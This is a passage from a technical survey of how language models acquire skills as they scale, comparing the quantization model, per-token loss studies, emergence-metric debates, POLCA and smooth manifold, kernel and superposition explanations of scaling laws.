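A network that has learned skills separately may not be able to combine them. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that the ability to combine skills follows from falling loss. Unlike the quantization model, their theory assumes the scaling laws and derives conclusions about skills from them.

Arora and Goyal (2023) model text as a large collection of short pieces, each of which requires k skills drawn at random. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model has understood a piece, for example by asking whom a pronoun refers to. A model's competence at a skill is the share of pieces requiring that skill on which it answers correctly, so a model can have a skill partially. The theory rests on the assumption that a model's loss on these questions closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text.

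Suppose that a model makes serious mistakes on 10% of the pieces. In principle, these mistakes could all involve a small number of skills. But because each piece mixes k random skills, it is very unlikely that so many pieces all rely heavily on the same few. Arora and Goyal's theorem turns this into a guarantee. With eight skills per piece, at least 80% of skills have an error rate of no more than about 31%. If the model makes mistakes on only 5% of pieces, the limit falls to about 17%. (These two figures are calculated from the theorem's condition.)

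The same argument extends to pairs of skills. If the pieces are joined in twos, each double piece requires k random pairs of skills and is up to twice as likely to contain a mistake. If scaling then halves the loss, double pieces return to the error rate that single pieces had before, and the guarantee that used to hold for single skills now holds for pairs. Arora and Goyal assume that a tenfold increase in scale roughly halves the excess loss. Pairs of skills therefore reach the old level of single skills at ten times the scale, and groups of four reach it at a hundred times.

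With 10,000 skills there are more than 400 trillion groups of four, far too many for a training set to contain. A model that can handle even a tenth of them must be combining skills in ways that did not appear in its training data.

The argument depends heavily on skills being mixed at random. In real text, skills occur in clusters, and a piece that needs one kind of mathematics probably needs others. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters, such as science and news, but their theory cannot predict how quickly the loss falls within each. It also leaves out prerequisites between skills. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) adds them by arranging skills in levels. A network acquires a higher-level skill only if it has learned all the lower-level skills that skill requires and at least one concept associated with it.

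When a skill depends on several others, steady progress can look sudden. Suppose a skill needs five randomly chosen lower-level skills. A network that has learned half of the lower-level skills will have all five about 3% of the time, and one that has learned 90% will have all five about 59% of the time.

### The order of learning in language models

Emmy Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested whether real language models learn simple skills before the skills that combine them, and whether different models learn in the same order. (Ziming Liu was the first author of the work on the Domino effect.) Emmy Liu and colleagues wrote 91 tasks, 53 of them simple, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 chained simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING" or translating a Spanish word and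 writing the result backwards.

They ran these tasks on copies of models saved at about 20 points during training. The models came from four families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. A task counted as learned when a model's accuracy first exceeded a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models, and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The models learned copying and simple pronoun resolution early, then changes of case, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge, and finally a long tail of harder and chained tasks.

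The agreement held between families trained on different mixtures of text. Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from the same developers, had a correlation of 0.87, although Amber trained mostly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture with a lot of code. The original model predicts a common order if the mixtures contained similar skills in similar proportions, but a common order of difficulty would produce the same agreement.

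In 54 of the 76 cases that Emmy Liu and colleagues counted, a chained task appeared no earlier than its parts. In 19 it appeared before one part, and in 3 before both. Those 3 cases all involved the task of giving the first letter of a text. The simple version of that task used whole phrases, such as "the cat went up the tree", while at least some of the chained versions used single words, so the simple version may have been harder than the chained ones.

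The 54 cases are weaker evidence of dependence than they seem. A tie counts in favour of the hypothesis, and a chained task that a model never learns cannot come before its parts. For example, accuracy on most chains that involved writing a word backwards stayed at zero throughout training. The predicted order can also arise because the model must get every step of a chain right. A model that gets each of two steps right 85% of the time, with independent errors, will get the chain right 72% of the time. It will reach the 80% threshold on both parts before it does on the chain, even if learning the parts did nothing to help it learn the chain.

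Emmy Liu and colleagues also defined learning as the point when a model first reached a given fraction of its own best score on a task. Under this definition, the consistency between models dropped sharply.

| Definition of having learned a task | Mean correlation between models (36 pairs) |
|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 |
| 80% accuracy, held for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 |
| Half of the model's own best score | 0.53 |
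| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 |

They attribute the drop to weak models, which can reach half of a very low best score without being able to do the task at all. This must account for some of it. But if models learned each task in a single jump from failure to near-perfect accuracy, every definition in the table would pick out almost the same moment for any task a model did learn. The size of the drop suggests that accuracy on many tasks improves gradually or levels off partway, which is hard to reconcile with one all-or-nothing quantum per task and easier to reconcile with tasks that draw on many quanta.

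In a further test, Emmy Liu and colleagues used the models' internal activity to predict how they learn chained tasks. For each task, they extracted a *function vector*, an average of the network's internal state while it gives correct answers. They then predicted a chained task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar vectors, without using the chained task's own scores. The predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks for the prediction, the average error in accuracy grew by 13.5 percentage points. The way models learn chained tasks evidently has common features that the tasks' parts do not account for, and combining skills may itself be something a model has to learn.

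## The search for discrete skills in language models

Accuracy on a whole task is a coarse measure of whether skills are discrete. Translation, for example, may draw on hundreds of quanta, so its score could rise gradually even if a model learns each one abruptly. The loss on a single token is a much finer measure, and researchers can track it across models of different sizes or over one training run. If networks learn indivisible skills, the loss on at least some tokens should fall in one step.

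### Losses on single tokens

Michaud and colleagues looked for such steps in the seven Pythia models whose scaling exponents they had measured. They recorded each model's loss on about 10 million individual tokens.

In multitask sparse parity, a half-trained network has a loss close to 0 on the puzzles it has learned and about 0.69 nats (one bit), the loss of guessing between two answers, on the others. In the Pythia models, token losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them, but there was no second peak for unsolved tokens. The low-loss tokens added little to the mean loss, most of which came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, where the model had given the right token a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024.

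This counts against the simplest version of the quantization model, in which every prediction has a loss of b until the network learns the right quantum and a loss of a afterwards. It is weaker evidence against the general idea. A network that is guessing has a higher loss on a rare word than on a common one, so the losses on unlearned tokens should vary widely. The losses on learned tokens should vary widely too, because the part of the loss that no model can remove differs from token to token. Michaud and colleagues left it to later work to check whether the full distribution fits any existing theory of scaling.

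They also plotted the loss on individual tokens against model size. The loss on some tokens dropped at one size, but more typically it improved at several. They interpreted tokens whose loss drops once as monogenic and the others as polygenic, because the loss on a token that depends on several quanta should fall a little each time a network is large enough to add another of them. On this interpretation, most tokens are polygenic, and they vary in how many quanta they need.

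### What "polygenic" can absorb

Suppose a token's loss is 6.0 in the smallest Pythia model and falls to 5.2, 4.1, 3.3, 2.6, 1.9 and 1.5 in the six larger ones. Either a smooth process or six quanta, one for each improvement, could produce these numbers. If there is no limit on the number of quanta, or on how little each one contributes, the discrete account can match any smooth improvement as closely as one likes. For a single token, it therefore rules out only a loss that rises as the network grows.

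The tokens with sharp drops are also weaker evidence than they look. Each of the seven models is on average about 2.6 times the size of the one before, so a loss that fell gradually while the network doubled in size could look like a single step. Michaud and colleagues found the sharp curves by inspecting many tokens and presented them as extreme examples, and they acknowledged that noise might explain the drops. A pattern that arises by chance on one token in 1,000 would turn up 10,000 times in a sample of 10 million.

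Geneticists can defend the claim that a trait is polygenic because they can identify genes without first measuring the trait. The equivalent for quanta would be a way to identify them without relying on the shape of a token's loss curve. The theory could then make testable predictions about which tokens should improve together.

Michaud and colleagues called the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest assumption". They wrote that language models typically seem to improve gradually, and that a smooth underlying process might explain this more simply than a very large number of hidden jumps. Several rival theories propose such a process.

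Aarohi Srivastava and colleagues found, on a large collection of tests, that some tasks improve gradually with scale and others suddenly. In the quantization model, a task improves gradually if its quanta are spread widely along the Q Sequence, and suddenly if it needs only one quantum or several that lie close together. This can be used to explain either result after it is observed, but not to predict which one will occur.

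To forecast when a network will learn a skill, researchers would need to estimate how often the skill helps predict the training text, as Michaud and colleagues suggest doing. If a skill took 800 examples to learn, as each parity puzzle did in Nam and colleagues' experiment, and helped with one token in a billion, a network would need about 800 billion tokens to learn it. But few skills are simple enough for anyone to count how often they help.

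### Jumps in scores and jumps in loss

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo raised a different objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the reported sudden abilities are artefacts of the metrics researchers chose. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct answer can make steady progress look like a jump.

If a correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of answering correctly is that probability raised to the tenth power.

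| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Chance that the whole answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

On a test that requires ten correct tokens in a row, a model that improves from 50% to 70% accuracy per token barely raises its score, even though its loss nearly halves. Improving from 80% to 95% is a smaller gain in accuracy and a smaller drop in loss, yet it raises the score from 11% to 60%. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the ability had appeared suddenly.

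This objection does not apply to a sharp drop in the loss on one token. The loss does not depend on getting a whole string of tokens right or reaching a pass mark, and it is the quantity that training reduces. So the tokens on which the Pythia models improved sharply at a single model size are better evidence of a jump than any exact-match score, if the drops are not noise.

The loss is logarithmic, however, so it magnifies changes in very small probabilities. If a model raises the probability of the right token from one in a million to one in a thousand, the loss falls from 13.8 to 6.9, but the model will still almost never produce that token. The loss can therefore drop sharply without any change that a user would notice, just as scores can rise sharply while the loss declines smoothly.

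The choice of horizontal axis also matters. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) proposes plotting abilities against a model's loss instead of its size or training compute. Its researchers trained more than 30 language models of different sizes on different amounts of data, using the same text corpus, tokenization and architecture, and tested them on 12 datasets. A model's loss predicted its performance on these tasks, whether it was a small model with a lot of training or a larger one with less.

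The quantization model implies this result, because if all networks learn the same quanta in the same order, two networks with the same loss have learned the same quanta, regardless of how they reached that loss. But a theory in which a single continuous quantity determines both loss and abilities would imply the same result. Because all the models trained on the same text, the result also provides little evidence about networks that learned from different mixtures of text.

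The metric dispute is still open, partly because the two sides are arguing about different things. The table is simple arithmetic, and accepting it is compatible with believing in discrete skills. Schaeffer and colleagues showed how scores can jump without a jump in the network, but the smooth curves underneath could still be made of smaller jumps. By 2025, research on whether they are had moved from benchmark scores to losses on single tokens, although the textbook definition of emergence is still based on scores.

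### Repeated runs

Michaud and colleagues had only one training run for each model size, so a jump in a token's loss from one size to the next could be an accident of one model doing unusually well or badly on that token. They wrote that several runs at each size, with different random seeds, would make a better test. The seed determines the random choices in a run, such as the starting parameters. One could then average each token's loss over the seeds and see whether it falls smoothly as the models grow.

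Averaging the loss on a token over several runs could hide discrete learning. Suppose every run learns the token's quantum in one jump, but some do so at 100 million parameters and others only at 400 million. The average loss would then fall gradually. To detect the jumps, one would have to compare the separate runs at a size in between, where some should have a low loss on the token and the rest a high one. If learning is gradual, most runs should be somewhere in the middle. This could well matter in practice, since small networks in the parity experiments often differed in which puzzles they learned.

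*PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes. The paper compares the runs' performance on downstream tasks, their internal representations and how their parameters change during training, and finds that language modelling is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. These findings concern whole models, and ten runs with nearly the same overall performance could still learn any given token gradually or in one jump. The runs could be used to check which happens.

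*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) provides the closest evidence on single tokens. It tracked the loss on 1 million unseen tokens through five training runs of English language models. The loss on individual tokens often rose or fell suddenly, and these changes were consistent across runs. Pure noise would not repeat from run to run, so many of the jumps appear to be real events in training. However, these jumps occurred over training time, while the token losses in the 2023 work dropped as model size increased.

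The sudden increases in per-token loss are hard to explain with the quantization model, in which a token should never become harder to predict during training. Interference between overlapping skills, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, could explain them, but the loss would then depend on more than the number of quanta the network has learned.

Other findings in the same study agree better with the theory. The models learned frequent tokens earlier, reached a lower final loss on them and were less likely to forget them. Predictions of frequent tokens also varied less, within and between runs. These effects were stronger for tokens that are likely given the few words before them. Learning frequent tokens first roughly matches the theory, in which a network learns skills in order of how often they are used. But a token's frequency differs from how often a quantum is used, because many different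 skills may help to predict the word "the". A network that learned everything gradually would probably also learn common words first.

Researchers have also found repeatable stages in training at a much larger scale than single tokens. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Lajoie, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured the shape of the internal representations in two families of models, OLMo and Pythia. One of their measures estimates how many independent directions the representations effectively occupy. The loss fell almost steadily throughout pretraining, but the geometry changed non-monotonically, in three distinct phases.

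*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares training runs that present text in different orders, for instance with easier material first. It fits a hidden Markov model, which describes a series of measurements as the output of a system moving between a few unobserved states. Runs with different orderings went through the same sequence of states. The paper shows this for a model of 14 million parameters, with several random seeds for the small models.

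A hidden Markov model divides even a gradually changing series into a limited number of states, so finding phases this way is not evidence of discreteness. The shared sequence does mean that the order of learning depends only weakly on the order of the text. Three phases, or a handful, are also far fewer than the thousands of separate quanta that the quantization model requires. A phase could contain many skills that the network learns at about the same time, or one broad, continuous change.

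### Clustering tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues also tried to find quanta without using scaling curves. Their method, *Quanta Discovery from Gradients*, compares the gradients of the loss on individual tokens. If a network uses the same internal module to predict two tokens, the gradients for that module's parameters should be similar. If it uses different modules, the gradients should overlap little. They applied the method to the smallest Pythia model, with 19 million parameters, in the following steps:

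1. Choose 10,000 tokens that the model predicts correctly with a loss under 0.1, which corresponds to a probability above 90%. A model has no mechanism to find for a token that it cannot predict, and they thought that tokens with a very low loss were more likely to be monogenic.
2. Leave out tokens that the model could get right by copying, that is, where the last three tokens already occurred together earlier in the text. Such tokens are very common, and the method had trouble grouping them.
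3. Compute the gradient of the loss on each token with respect to the parameters, apart from the embedding, output and normalisation parameters, and write it as one long list of numbers.
4. Divide each list by its length, so that only its direction matters. A token with a large gradient then counts no more than one with a small gradient.
5. Calculate the angle between every pair of gradients, about 50 million pairs in all, and convert it into a similarity between 0 and 1. Gradients that point the same way have a similarity of 1, perpendicular ones 0.5 and opposite ones 0.
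6. Group the tokens by *spectral clustering*. This treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network, uses the network's main patterns of connection to place the tokens in a simpler space, and divides them there into a number of clusters that the researcher chooses.

Many, but not all, of the 400 clusters were coherent. One contained numbers that continue a sequence, such as the next item in a numbered list, where the same rule gives different tokens in different cases. Most clusters involved a single predicted token, usually for one consistent reason. Michaud and colleagues repeated the analysis on a model trained on simple children's stories and found a cluster for "time" after "Once upon a", another for the opening quotation mark before speech, and a more abstract one for choosing the right noun when the story had already mentioned it.

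These clusters look more like heuristics than general algorithms, but this is partly because the study used a very small model and the tokens it predicts most easily. Tokens with near-zero loss contribute almost nothing to the mean loss, so the method identifies skills the network has already learned, while the scaling law depends on those it has not. Michaud and colleagues describe the clusters as examples of skills for others to study and say that clustering does not explain how the network carries them out.

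Michaud and colleagues then used the cluster sizes to test the theory's central assumption. If each cluster is a quantum, its size should show how often predicting text requires that quantum. The sizes, plotted against rank on logarithmic axes, should lie on a line with a slope of −(α+1), or about −1.08 given the Pythia models' exponent α of 0.083. The right number of clusters is unknown, so they drew a curve for each of many choices and measured the slope of the curves' shared outer edge. Between the 100th and 1,000th clusters, the slope was about −1.24.

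They put the uncertainty in the slope at 0.2 or more and concluded that the result was very roughly compatible with the theory. Part of their evidence for the uncertainty came from a simulation. They generated artificial gradients for 1,000 subtasks, added random noise until the curves looked like those of the language model, and found that the estimated slope differed from the true one by around 0.2.

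A second control used a network trained on multitask sparse parity, where the true slope was −1.4 by design. The method returned about −1.1, an error of 0.3, even though the task had cleanly separate skills and the network had solved the tokens used. If the method flattened the language model's slope by the same amount, the true slope would be about −1.54, well outside the margin around the prediction. Nobody knows whether the error carries over, since the two networks differ in almost every respect.

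An uncertainty of 0.2 in the slope matters because α is the slope minus 1, and the number of skills needed to lower the loss depends on 1/α. The table applies the formula for the excess loss to slopes within 0.2 of the measured one.

| Slope | α | Growth in the number of quanta that halves the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1.04 | 0.04 | about 34 million× |
| −1.08 (predicted) | 0.083 | about 4,200× |
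| −1.24 (measured) | 0.24 | about 18× |
| −1.34 | 0.34 | about 8× |
| −1.44 | 0.44 | about 5× |

The result is thus compatible both with a network in which a few common skills provide most of the benefit and with one in which a very large number of rare skills provide nearly all of it. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34 is closer to the measurement than the prediction that Michaud and colleagues were testing is. If the error is 0.3, as in the parity control, the range includes slopes shallower than −1. With such a slope, the frequencies of an infinite list of skills would not have a finite sum, and the derivation of the scaling law would fail.

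It is hard to see what ordinary result would have contradicted the theory. Any slope from about −0.88 to −1.28 would have been within 0.2 of the prediction. Word frequencies in text have a slope of about −1, and most clusters contained a single predicted token, so cluster sizes would probably have followed a similar curve whether or not the network had discrete skills. The sample was also small for this test. If 1,000 quanta with the predicted frequencies shared 10,000 tokens, the 100th most frequent would have about 12 tokens and the 1,000th about one.

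Some clusters resemble recognisable skills, which is better evidence than the slope. The resemblance shows that gradients carry information about the reason for a prediction as well as the predicted token. But the clustering puts every token in exactly one group, which assumes that all tokens are monogenic, an assumption Michaud and colleagues called likely unrealistic.

### Breakthroughs inside a smooth curve

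Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to remove that assumption. They argue that sudden improvements occur throughout training, but that the mean loss hides them. It averages over tokens, and the loss on each token adds up the effects of all the skills that token needs. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), separates both the tokens and the effects of the skills.

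Training moves a network's parameters through a space with one dimension per parameter, and each movement can be split into parts along different directions. Between two saved copies of the network, one direction's contribution to the change in a token's loss is roughly the distance moved in that direction times the slope of the token's loss along it. For example, moving 0.02 along a direction where the slope is −15 lowers the loss by about 0.3. POLCA adds a correction for curvature, since the slope changes along the way. Summing the contributions over training gives each token a separate loss curve for every direction.

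Kangaslahti and colleagues computed, at regular points in training, the directions in which the loss surface curves most sharply, and kept each new one perpendicular to the earlier ones. They discarded directions along which the average loss rose, because these mostly reflect the network swinging back and forth. For each remaining direction, they grouped tokens whose curves changed in similar ways at similar times. A token can therefore belong to different groups in different directions, which allows the method to represent polygenic tokens.

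The researchers first tried this on three-digit addition, with a transformer of 9 million parameters. In 367 + 285 = 652, the middle digit of the answer depends on adding 6 and 8 and on the 1 carried from the units. Adding the digits and carrying are two skills, and most digits of an answer can need both. The test set had 1,250 sums, or 5,000 output digits, and they measured the loss on each digit every 20 training steps.

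Grouping the digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position in the answer, because the network learned different positions at different times, but it did not separate digits that involved a carry from those that didn't. With POLCA, the first direction yielded a group of almost entirely thousands digits, and the second yielded a group in which 90% of the digits involved a carry. The table compares POLCA with simpler methods, including an older one that splits the loss by individual parameters.

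| What the method groups by | Largest share of carries in any group | Groups whose breakthrough comes after step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each digit | 51% | 0% |
| Change in that loss | 52% | 0% |
| Contribution of single parameters | 79% | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 97% | 35.5% |

By step 1,000 the mean loss had levelled off, so the last column counts improvements that an ordinary loss curve would not reveal. The first column of results is stronger evidence, because Kangaslahti and colleagues gave the method no information about which sums involved carrying. A group that is 97% carries is hard to explain unless the network treats carrying as something separate. But 97% is the best figure among many groups, and a method that looks at each direction separately forms more groups, so it has more chances to produce a pure one.

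The last column is less informative than it seems because the paper places a breakthrough at the point where a curve's rate of change shifts most. Even a curve that bends gently has such a point, so the measure shows when a group changed but not how abruptly. Some of the plotted curves do change sharply, but there is no count of how many of the 35.5% do.

In their second experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and applied POLCA to 12,600 tokens. They started with 30 directions and dropped four because the loss rose along them. In 22 of the other 26, at least one group of tokens had a simple grammatical description, which they defined as one where at most two parts of speech covered 70% of the group. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained appositive noun phrases, which rename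 the noun before them. The same direction also had a group of similar phrases that were not appositives, such as items in a list, and a step that helped with one group tended to hurt the other a little.

The ordinary loss on these groups stayed smooth, and groups based on the ordinary loss showed breakthroughs only very early in training. The paper gives this as the reason to split the loss by direction. It concludes that training in high dimensions typically involves a series of breakthroughs at various scales. A breakthrough suggests that the model either has the concept or lacks it, "with little middle ground".

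That conclusion goes further than the evidence. When the loss on a group of tokens falls smoothly, the network's behaviour on those tokens improves smoothly, even if the loss can be divided into parts that change abruptly. A smooth total can be the sum of a sudden fall in one direction and gradual changes in others, but choosing different directions gives different parts. For the conclusion to hold, the directions would have to correspond to something the network uses, and the researchers acknowledge that each may mix several concepts. They call the ideal choice of directions an open question.

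Still, POLCA partly answers the complaint that "polygenic" can explain anything. It groups tokens by the timing of their changes, and researchers can then check the groups against independent labels such as "needs a carry". The groups matched the labels in arithmetic addition, where the researchers already knew the skills. Nobody has a list of the skills for Wikipedia text, and it is easier to find a description that fits a group after looking at it than to fix one in advance.

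Kangaslahti and colleagues tested the method only on three-layer networks, because the curvature takes a lot of computation and the method needs copies of the network saved frequently during training. They think directions that take less computation to find would work nearly as well on larger models.

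## Explanations of scaling without discrete skills

The loss on most tokens falls gradually as networks grow, and the skill-based account has to assume many hidden jumps to reproduce this. Other theories assume gradual improvement and also derive a power law. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) counted at least three explanations of scaling laws and described the causes as poorly understood. Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, point out that sparse features, hierarchy and low dimension can each produce a power law. A good fit to a power law therefore does not favour discrete skills over other explanations, and the theories have to be compared on more detailed predictions.

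Some power laws need almost no assumptions about the data. As a small network of fixed size is trained on more examples, its loss approaches the best value that a network of that size can reach. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that the remaining gap shrinks as 1/D, where D is the number of examples, because chance differences between training sets shrink at that rate. If the data stay fixed and the network gets wider, the gap to the limiting loss shrinks as 1/width. They measured exponents close to 1 in both settings, across various datasets and architectures. The joint quanta law also gives an exponent of 1 for networks that grow on fixed data (in parameters rather than width), so finding that exponent is not evidence for skills.

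The rival theories are meant to explain the exponents that vary from task to task and are usually below 1. These exponents appear when one resource is scarce and the other is plentiful.

### Fitting a smooth function ever more finely

A photograph of a face has thousands of pixels, but if only the angle, lighting and expression vary, the photographs form a surface with few dimensions inside the space of all possible images. Researchers call such a surface the *data manifold* and its number of dimensions, d, the *intrinsic dimension*. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) propose in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that a network fits a smooth function on this surface, and that a larger network fits it in finer detail.

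The exponent follows in a few lines. Let the right answer be a smooth function of d numbers, each between 0 and 1, and cut the space of inputs into small cubes with sides of length s. This takes

N = s^-d

cubes. Assume that the network has about one adjustable piece per parameter, and that it fits a flat piece in each cube, as networks with the common ReLU activation function do. A smooth curve departs from its tangent in proportion to the square of the distance, so the error in each cube grows as s². The loss is the square of the error and grows as s⁴. Since s = N^(−1/d),

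L − L_∞ ∝ N^(−4/d), and so α_N = 4/d

Cross-entropy gives the same exponent because, near the correct probabilities, the excess loss also grows as the square of the error. If the network could fit only a constant in each cube, the exponent would be 2/d.

With d = 8, halving the side of the cubes takes 256 times as many parameters and cuts the excess loss to a sixteenth, so the exponent is 0.5. With d = 50, the exponent is 0.08, and halving the side takes about 10^15 times as many parameters. This would explain why power laws with small exponents hold over such a long range of sizes, because even a huge increase in parameters improves the resolution only modestly. On this account, every example gets slightly easier each time the network grows, and nothing is learned all at once.

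Sharma and Kaplan measured α_N and d separately. They generated data with random "teacher" networks whose output depended on 2 to 19 inputs, and trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate them. They estimated d from the distances between neighbouring patterns of activity in the students' last hidden layer. Across the teachers, 4/α_N was almost equal to d. When they replaced the squared error with the error to the power p, the exponent became about 2p/d, as the derivation implies. Small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled pictures, matched the formula quite well. The power laws on three other image collections were less clear.

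The theory fit language models less well. The Kaplan exponent of 0.076 implies a d of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a d of at least 90 in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which implies an exponent of at most 0.044. They had expected 4/d to be a lower limit on the exponent, since a function with special structure is easier to fit than a generic one. In one of their experiments, the output was the sum of two functions, each of three inputs. The data had six dimensions, but the loss scaled as if there were only three, because the student networks could fit the two functions separately.

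Language may well have structure of this kind. But once the equation becomes an inequality, any exponent above 0.044 agrees with the theory, so the language result is a weak test. Subtracting a floor from the loss widens the gap, because the exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues implies a d of about 12. The measurement of d is also uncertain. Sharma and Kaplan found that their method was fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions but usually underestimated higher dimensions, and they measured a d of only about 7 within a single passage of text. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) still described it as unclear how such theories apply to language models.

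Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to data. With D examples spread over a d-dimensional surface, the distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d). If the network interpolates between examples with flat pieces, the loss falls as D^(−4/d), and

α_D = α_N = 4/d

They also merged the 100 kinds of object in CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader categories while keeping the pictures the same, and the data exponent did not change. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures had a strong effect on it. They suggest that the networks mostly learn the structure of the inputs and relatively little about the task. The merging result fits poorly with a theory in which the exponent reflects the skills a task requires, because telling broad categories apart should require fewer skills. It does not refute the theory, since the frequencies of the remaining skills could still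 follow the same power law.

### A sum over modes in place of a sum over quanta

Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input from the known answers for similar inputs, using a fixed formula, the *kernel*, to measure similarity. This is equivalent to fitting a weighted sum of fixed patterns, called *modes*. Strong modes typically describe broad trends, and weak ones add fine detail. Very wide neural networks behave almost exactly like kernel regression when training changes their parameters only slightly.

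Let λ_i be the strength of the i-th mode, and suppose that λ_i ∝ i^-(α_K+1). Bahri and colleagues show that, roughly, a network that is large enough and has seen D examples has learned the D strongest modes. Its loss is then the sum of the others:

loss after D examples ∝ λ_(D+1) + λ_(D+2) + … ∝ D^(−α_K)

In the quantization model, the excess loss of a network with n quanta is

excess loss after n quanta ∝ p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ∝ n^-α

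Blake Bordelon and colleagues had earlier split the error of a kernel method into a sum over modes. Michaud and colleagues split error into a sum over quanta and draw the parallel with that work. The two sums have the same form and produce a power law in the same way.

The spectral account and the quantization model predict different data exponents because every example contains every mode to some degree, but only some examples need a given skill. Each noise-free example gives one equation that involves all the modes, so D examples are enough to fix about D of them. A network learns a skill only after training on enough examples that need it, so the number of skills grows only as D^(1/(α+1)). The spectral account therefore gives α_D = α_N = α_K, while the quantization model gives a data exponent of α/(α+1).

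Modes also improve gradually, like the skills in a one-layer model. The contribution of mode i to the loss after time t is proportional to e^(−2ηλ_i t), where η is the learning rate. In half the time a mode's loss takes to fall by 50%, it falls by 29%. In the two-layer model of Nam and colleagues, with a starting strength of one ten-thousandth, a skill's loss has fallen by only about 1% at the corresponding point.

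This difference does not appear in the exponent for training time. The loss falls as t^(−α_K/(α_K+1)), as it does in the one-layer model, and this is also the quantization model's formula for training steps.

The manifold theory is closely related to this one. On a d-dimensional manifold, the strengths of a smooth kernel's modes must fall at least as fast as a certain power law, and α_K is then proportional to 1/d in the generic case. Bahri and colleagues tested the link between modes and loss on shrunken images of handwritten digits, using networks with fixed random hidden layers. The strengths of the modes followed a power law whose exponent agreed with the exponents for how the loss scaled with data and parameters.

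*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), by Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully, applies the idea to data generated from hidden features with power-law strengths. They use a *random-feature model*, in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only the output weights. They solve it exactly and derive a joint scaling law for parameters and data, which the original quantization model lacks.

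Frozen features are also the main weakness. Real networks change their hidden layers during training, and Bahri and colleagues found that trained features scaled noticeably better than random ones. Abrupt learning also depends on trained features, since the plateau in the two-layer model occurs because both layers are adjustable and multiply each other. A model with one adjustable layer lacks this mechanism, which could make a skill appear suddenly, so its success at predicting power laws does not show that real networks lack the mechanism too.

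### More features than dimensions

Even if networks of every size contain every feature, larger networks can still perform better if their features overlap less. A language model's internal state at each position in a text is a list of m numbers, where m is the network's *width*. A network could store m features without any overlap by giving each its own perpendicular direction. Interpretability researchers think that networks store many more than m features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called *superposition*. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

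*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, studies how this cost depends on width. The authors used a small model that compresses a long list of rarely active features into m numbers and then reconstructs them. By changing the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, they could control how much superposition the model used. There are two cases:

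- **Weak superposition.** The model stores roughly the m most frequent features cleanly and drops the rest. The loss comes from the dropped features, so it follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do, and the exponent depends on those frequencies. This is close to the quantization model, with features in place of quanta.
- **Strong superposition.** The model stores all the features, and the loss comes from interference. Two random directions in m dimensions have a squared overlap of about 1/m. The loss therefore falls as roughly 1/m for a broad class of feature frequencies, whether or not these follow a power law.

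When Yizhou Liu and colleagues checked open language models, the results favoured the second case. They found that the models represent more features than they have dimensions, and that their loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to width. They also found the scaling laws of Hoffmann and colleagues consistent with this.

Ari Brill, first author on the percolation paper, estimated in earlier work that the width m of the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained grows as N^0.387, where N is the number of parameters. By this rough calculation, a loss that falls as 1/m has a parameter exponent of 0.387, fairly close to their measured 0.34. The measured exponent corresponds to 0.88 in width.

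If this is the right explanation, α_N depends mainly on how engineers divide extra parameters between width and depth. Widening a network without deepening it makes N grow roughly as m², which would give an exponent of 0.5 for the same text. The exponent would then not measure how rare skills are, and a small α would not imply a long tail of rare skills.

But the agreement depends on the loss floor. If the Pythia models had the same proportions, the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues fitted without a floor would correspond to a loss that falls as about m^−0.2, much more slowly than 1/m. The theory also covers only how a network stores features, not how it computes with them. Even if networks of every size stored every feature, they could still acquire one at a time the procedures that use those features.

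### Random clusters that give both pictures

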